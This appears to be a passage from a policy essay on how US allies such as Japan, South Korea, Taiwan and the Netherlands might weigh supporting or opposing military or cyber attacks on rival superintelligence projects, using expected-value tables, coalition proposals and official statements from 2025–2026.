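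An ally's objection may carry little weight even when its help matters. In the nuclear example, the striking power put its own H at 30 and held back once it gave its ally's losses a weight of 0.15. Suppose its leaders now think that losing the AI race would mean permanent subjection, and put H at 1,000. A strike that cut the chance of losing by only 0.1 would be worth 100 to them. Their own expected loss from retaliation is 3 and their ally's is 60, so they would strike even if they gave the ally's losses the same weight as their own.

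*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), a study of how states might behave if AI came to do most AI research, predicts that a superpower falling behind might attack the leader in desperation. If it could see the leader's progress clearly, it would at some point realize that it had one last chance to avoid defeat. An attack would be most likely at that point, and objections from the leader's neighbors would have the least influence.

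The analogy is also imperfect because the targets differ. Seoul was Washington's ally and Pyongyang's enemy, but Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands depend on the United States, which is an AI power itself. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that so far only Washington seems to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence. If those governments came to fear any superintelligence, and not only a Chinese one, they would have to restrain the United States, which protects them.

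Everything else turns on whether the neighbor would fear the counterblow more than the project's success.

### The case for opposing an attack

North Korea had at most a few bombs' worth of plutonium in 1994, and Iran had no nuclear weapon in 2026. The United States and China already have nuclear missiles, so an attack on either country's AI project could lead to nuclear war before the project had produced anything dangerous. A neighbor that supported the attack would have to accept that risk immediately to avoid a harm that might never come.

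Both countries also have economic leverage. China used it to punish South Korea, a U.S. ally, for agreeing to host THAAD. The United States could cut off access to AI, and it briefly did so in June 2026. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) write in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* that Washington ordered Anthropic to end all foreign access to two of its models, Mythos and Fable, less than two weeks after the company announced that it was extending access to Mythos to institutions in 15 partner countries. Washington also barred OpenAI from publicly releasing GPT-5.6, and later lifted both restrictions. Nobody had attacked an American AI project, but the order showed how quickly Washington could cut off its allies if some of them helped with an attack.

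It would also be hard to know whether a dangerous system was close to being built. Inspectors can estimate how many bombs a stock of plutonium would make, but no similar measure exists for an AI project. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank IAPS, sets out arguments on whether China would recognize an approaching American superintelligence in time. Even rapid progress would probably be slow enough at first for China to notice. But China could follow the research accurately and still misjudge its effects, because predicting what an unprecedented technology will do is much harder than spying on its development.

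A smaller state would have the same problem and fewer spies. It might have to rely on intelligence from the ally that wanted to attack, and the mistaken American claims about Iraq's weapons in 2003 give it good reason to be wary.

Governments may also underestimate the danger. Leicht argues in *The Awareness Gap* that AI middle powers, meaning advanced economies other than the United States and China, don't appreciate how far and how fast AI is advancing. If he is right, some of them would oppose an attack because their estimate of H is too low, and better information could change their minds. By contrast, few people thought Kim Young-sam opposed bombing Yongbyon because he didn't understand nuclear weapons.

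Finally, an attack might not delay the project for long. If the project resumed a year later in better-protected buildings, the neighbor would have suffered the retaliation and would still face the AI.

### The case for leading the effort

South Korea has been able to live beside a nuclear-armed North Korea since 2006 because deterrence can keep a bomb from being used. Deterrence might not work against a much more capable AI. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues that once AI did most AI research, the leading state's advantage would only grow, until that state could overpower every other or lost control of its AI systems. Nobody could reverse either outcome, and distance would give no protection. H would therefore rise for every country, while C would stay about the same.

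An exposed state could instead hope that its ally wins. The same researchers call this strategy the "Vassal's Wager" in a post about the study. For it to succeed, the ally would have to develop superintelligence first, keep control of it, avoid a devastating war, and then respect the sovereignty of the exposed state, which could no longer resist it. If each step had a 70 percent chance, given that the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all four would be only about 24 percent.

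Few exposed states could avoid this dependence by building the most advanced AI themselves. The United States and China host around 90 percent of the world's supercomputing capacity, according to *Capability club*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations. In 2024 they released 73 cutting-edge models, compared with 13 from all other countries combined. Masaaki Taira, who oversees AI policy in Japan's ruling party, said challenging the most advanced models head-on would be "a path to defeat," according to News On Japan's *Japan Can Still Compete in the AI Race, Says Former Digital Minister*. If everyone stops, a country that can't win the race gives up less than the leaders do.

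Some of these countries could seriously damage an AI project without military force, by withholding chips, memory or chipmaking machines. Phillips-Robins and colleagues conclude that control of such chokepoints would be useful in almost any future, and most useful in those where AI most threatens middle powers.

However, they want middle powers to use this leverage to keep their access to AI, not to stop its development. A newsletter from the research group Forethought goes further, advising countries such as Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to help the United States beat China and to use America's need for their help as leverage. A state can't fully follow this advice and also restrain the American project, because the chips it sells to gain influence in Washington speed up that project.

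The leverage would also fade. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* estimates that superpowers cut off by Taiwan, the Netherlands or South Korea would probably build their own supply chains in "a handful of years." Similarly, South Korea developed substitutes after Japan restricted exports of chipmaking materials to it in 2019, as Liu (2026) notes in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*. A country might waste its leverage by using it while the danger was still distant, but it might lose that leverage if it waited.

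### An AI version of the worked example

Suppose a frontline state is deciding whether to support an open attack on a neighbor's AI project. With the earlier retaliation figures, an r of 0.5 and a C of 120, its expected loss from retaliation is 60. If the project has a 0.2 chance of producing a dangerous system and the attack would halve that chance, q is 0.1. All these figures are illustrative.

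| Situation | q | H | Benefit (q × H) | Expected loss from retaliation | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open attack, harm similar to that of a nuclear neighbor | 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 60 | Opposes, by 50 |
| Open attack, irreversible harm | 0.1 | 1,000 | 100 | 60 | Favors, by 40 |
| The same, with a 5 percent chance of a nuclear war costing 1,000 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 100 | 110 | Opposes, by 10 |
| Irreversible harm, but a dangerous system is half as likely | 0.05 | 1,000 | 50 | 60 | Opposes, by 10 |
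| Irreversible harm, but another country is 90 percent likely to cause it anyway | 0.01 | 1,000 | 10 | 60 | Opposes, by 50 |
| Covert sabotage, harm similar to that of a nuclear neighbor | 0.02 | 100 | 2 | 4 | Opposes, by 2 |
| Covert sabotage, irreversible harm | 0.02 | 1,000 | 20 | 4 | Favors, by 16 |

The answer reverses if we assume the harm would be irreversible, and therefore much larger. The state supports an open attack once H is above 600, because 0.1 × 600 = 60. But a small chance of nuclear war, or a more skeptical estimate of how close the dangerous system is, is enough to make the state oppose the attack again.

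The row with a second country has no equivalent in the nuclear cases. Preventing a North Korean bomb was useful to Seoul even though other countries had bombs. But if another country is 90 percent likely to build an equally dangerous AI, destroying the first project prevents the catastrophe only in the remaining 10 percent of cases, so q falls from 0.1 to 0.01.

Whether this row applies depends on what the government fears. If it fears that humans will lose control of AI, it hardly matters whose AI escapes, and attacking one project achieves very little unless the others stop too. A government that fears only Chinese domination can ignore the American project when estimating q. So two governments could be equally afraid of AI and still disagree about bombing a Chinese data center.

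H also has no obvious upper limit, which makes the calculation easy to abuse. If leaders put H at a million, an attack that cut the chance of disaster by one in ten thousand would seem to be worth 100, and they would support it despite an expected loss of 60. Nobody can estimate such a small q reliably. Before accepting this kind of argument, a government should ask what the attack would delay and for how long.

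### When the attacker needs no bases

The last two rows of the table assume that sabotage over a network cuts the chance of a dangerous system by only 0.02, but also that the risk of retaliation rises by only 0.1 and the loss is 40. The state then supports the attack once H exceeds 200. With an H between 200 and 600, it would support sabotage but oppose an air raid. (If another country is 90 percent likely to build the system anyway, the state opposes even the sabotage, by 2.)

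The striking power may never consult the frontline state. A cyber operation run from Maryland doesn't need Japanese runways, so Japan could not block it by refusing access, but its banks and power companies would still be exposed to retaliation. If Japan learned of the operation only when the target hit back, it would have had no chance to object, and it would be too late to promise neutrality.

An ally might still be able to withhold help, such as intelligence about the target or access to its equipment suppliers. It could also demand a standing promise of consultation, as Britain did over atomic weapons, but the need for secrecy would give Washington another reason to avoid a firm commitment. Without such a promise, the ally might have no say until the sabotage had failed and Washington was considering something more dangerous.

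### Coalitions of middle powers

Alex Amadori and his co-authors want middle powers to work together to stop every superintelligence project, including the American and Chinese ones. Their proposed agreement could start without a superpower's support. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and limit imports of AI services from them. If an outsider pursued more dangerous research, members would escalate to sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, they could treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defense. Exposed states would therefore lead the coercion, possibly including force.

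The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 percent of both the world's economic output and its population. Until then, no member would have to confront a superpower. The European Union, Japan, Britain, South Korea, Canada and Australia together produce more than a quarter of the world's output but have only about 9 percent of its people. The coalition would therefore need India, or several other very populous countries, many of which have less influence over the chip supply.

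Amadori and his co-authors expect members to withstand retaliation by acting in unison. If every member imposed the same penalty at the same time, the target would have no obvious country to single out and would have to spread its retaliation over all of them. A critic replied in an online discussion that the United States could pressure members one at a time and make leaving early attractive. Amadori called this "a good point" that the first version of the proposal had not addressed. He suggested very heavy penalties for leaving, but thought the coalition would hold only if its members' leaders really believed in the danger.

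Members could share financial losses fairly easily. South Korea may have lost $7.5 billion in the THAAD dispute, which is less than 0.04 percent of the yearly output of a coalition that barely met the economic threshold. The other members could cover a loss of that size in full.

The coalition's members could not share the harm from a blockade of Taiwan or missile attacks on Okinawa in the same way. China could threaten the most exposed member to restrain the others, which is the hostage strategy used against a coalition instead of a single striking power. Penalties for leaving the coalition could make that member's position worse, because China would punish it for staying and its partners would punish it for giving in.

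The proposal is also most dangerous if the coalition acts late. Amadori and his co-authors accept that superpowers might put up with complete economic isolation if they thought superintelligence was within reach, and that stopping them might then take more extreme measures. If the coalition acted earlier, it could use milder measures, but it would have less evidence that the danger was real.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from MIRI, the research institute that criticized MAIM as a deterrent, instead proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, which would be the first members of its executive council. MIRI argues that the coalition could work without including every country if it controlled advanced chips, chip factories and cloud computing. This would be much safer for Taiwan or Japan, since neither superpower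 would be a target as long as both complied. But it depends on the United States and China agreeing, which the exposed states can't force.

Article XII of a draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would let a member sabotage or destroy another country's AI hardware if there were credible evidence of a superintelligence project, normally after trying measures such as sanctions. Members would promise not to retaliate against such actions if they were limited and necessary. That promise would not bind a country outside the treaty, so its neighbors would be as exposed as before. A member that had secretly broken the treaty's ban on superintelligence might also break its promise not to retaliate if it were bombed.

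In *The Coalition*, MIRI responds to doubts about whether states would join by citing rivals that fought a common enemy. China's Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to fight Japan, and the United States and Iran fought on the same side against the Islamic State in Iraq. These examples show that deeply hostile rivals can cooperate against a serious threat. But Japan and the Islamic State had already seized territory, so resisting them added little to the risk of being attacked. A coalition against superintelligence would have to act while its members were still at peace, as the Gulf states were in January 2026, so joining would add much more to that risk.

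Persuasion might achieve more than coercion. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to argue that, under certain conditions, a superpower would serve its own interests by introducing a moratorium on superintelligence. If those conditions hold, states exposed to retaliation could help by convincing the superpowers of the danger and offering to verify an agreement, neither of which would provoke a blockade.

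### What exposed governments have said

The Dutch dispute with Washington over ASML's machines is the closest thing so far to a test of the argument. The Netherlands had accepted some controls, and in September 2024 it required ASML to get a Dutch license to export two more machines, the 1970i and 1980i. The trade minister, Reinette Klever, said the decision was "for our security" because the chips could have military uses, according to Techzine's *Dutch government ‘harmonizes’ ASML restrictions with US*.

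In November 2026 a later Dutch government rejected the MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress that would impose much broader restrictions. It would give countries such as the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American limits on older chipmaking machines or face enforcement by Washington. The Dutch foreign ministry called the bill's reach beyond American territory "unacceptable," IO+ reported in *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). The government preferred to decide case by case which exports to allow.

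ASML earned a third of its €32.7 billion revenue from China in 2025. Its finance chief warned that a complete ban on servicing its machines there could cut revenue by 14 to 15 percent, or about €4.6 billion to €4.9 billion a year at the 2025 level. Analysts also warned that China might retaliate against European industry. But IO+ reports that the government's own objections were mainly about sovereignty, trade and whether the ban would work, so fear of retaliation was probably only one reason among several.

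Dutch doubts about whether the bill would work resemble the doubts about bombing a reactor. The government feared that the bill would encourage China to develop its own machines faster. Chinese memory makers had already stockpiled enough equipment for three years of expansion, so a ban on new sales would achieve little at first. A servicing ban would hurt sooner, because the quality of Chinese production would fall within 12 to 18 months.

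Washington could also get around a Dutch refusal by using its Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American export controls to some foreign goods made with American technology. An embargo therefore depends less on Dutch cooperation than it first appears to, much as an air campaign depended less on Saudi bases in 1998.

Japan faces the same 150-day demand, but no Japanese response to it has turned up. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi has instead spoken publicly about adopting AI and defending against it. In May 2026 she called protection against Mythos-assisted cyberattacks a "race against time" (*Responding to Mythos "Race Against Time"*). In its revised AI plan that July, her government called advanced AI a source of national strength as well as a cyber risk (Asia Today, *‘해킹하는 AI’ 등장 日 비상…금융·전력·통신 방어 강화*).

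In October, Takaichi called for an action plan to spread the use of AI, which she believes speeds up economic growth, according to *Japan to Compile Action Plan for Spreading AI Use*. *Japan to Declare Aim to Become AI Nation after U.S., China* (2026) reports that by late November, Japan was preparing to declare its aim of becoming the leading AI nation after the United States and China. Takaichi had also called for international cooperation on AI at a meeting hosted by France, but a government can want cooperation on safety or cybersecurity without wanting anyone to slow down.

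President Lee Jae Myung of South Korea told the UN Security Council in 2025 that it was time to "explore new governance structures" for the threats posed by AI, according to TRT World's *South Korea calls on UNSC, global community to unite*. In July 2026 he promised in San Francisco to make South Korea "an indispensable core country in the global AI supply chain." He also said that South Korea would help companies build AI infrastructure "under any circumstances," according to The Korea Herald's *Lee’s San Francisco declaration casts Korea as hub*. He was making a sales pitch to American AI executives, but these promises would be hard to reconcile with an embargo.

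At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that November, Lee offered to share South Korea's experience with AI and promoted a new regional AI center (*Lee outlines Korea's role in APEC cooperation on AI, energy, inclusive growth*, 2026). *Brokerage in the Black Box* describes South Korea as a swing state that delays, hedges and aligns selectively in AI governance. Lee's speeches fit that description, since he called for global rules while courting the companies building advanced AI and the governments competing over it.

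Taiwan has supported some export controls. In June 2025 it began requiring its companies to get permission before exporting to the Chinese technology companies Huawei and SMIC. This shows that Taiwan is willing to slow China's chip industry, though not necessarily to slow AI in general or help with an attack.

Any of these governments would have a lot to lose by leading a campaign for restraint. Trump said in September 2026 that he would not allow the "destruction" of the AI industry, according to Japan Today's *Trump says he will not tolerate attempts to slow AI growth*. An ally that called for a pause would oppose him on an issue he cared about and risk being abandoned, a fear that keeps many frontline states quiet.

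A US–China agreement could spare them that choice. The two countries announced a dialogue on AI in September 2026, but no South Korean statement on it, or on slowing AI development, has turned up. Two months later, Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen. They agreed on nothing significant, according to Gideon Rachman's Straits Times column *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026). Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) and Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) both recommend closer cooperation among middle powers. Brookings wants it to preserve their freedom to choose between the United States and China, a much more modest goal than stopping both.

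None of the official statements quoted here supports or opposes attacking an AI project. Some governments may have a private position, and one that expected to suffer the retaliation would have good reason not to announce it. Export licenses are poor evidence of that position. The Netherlands, for example, has restricted ASML's sales to China for years but could still oppose any attack on a Chinese data center.
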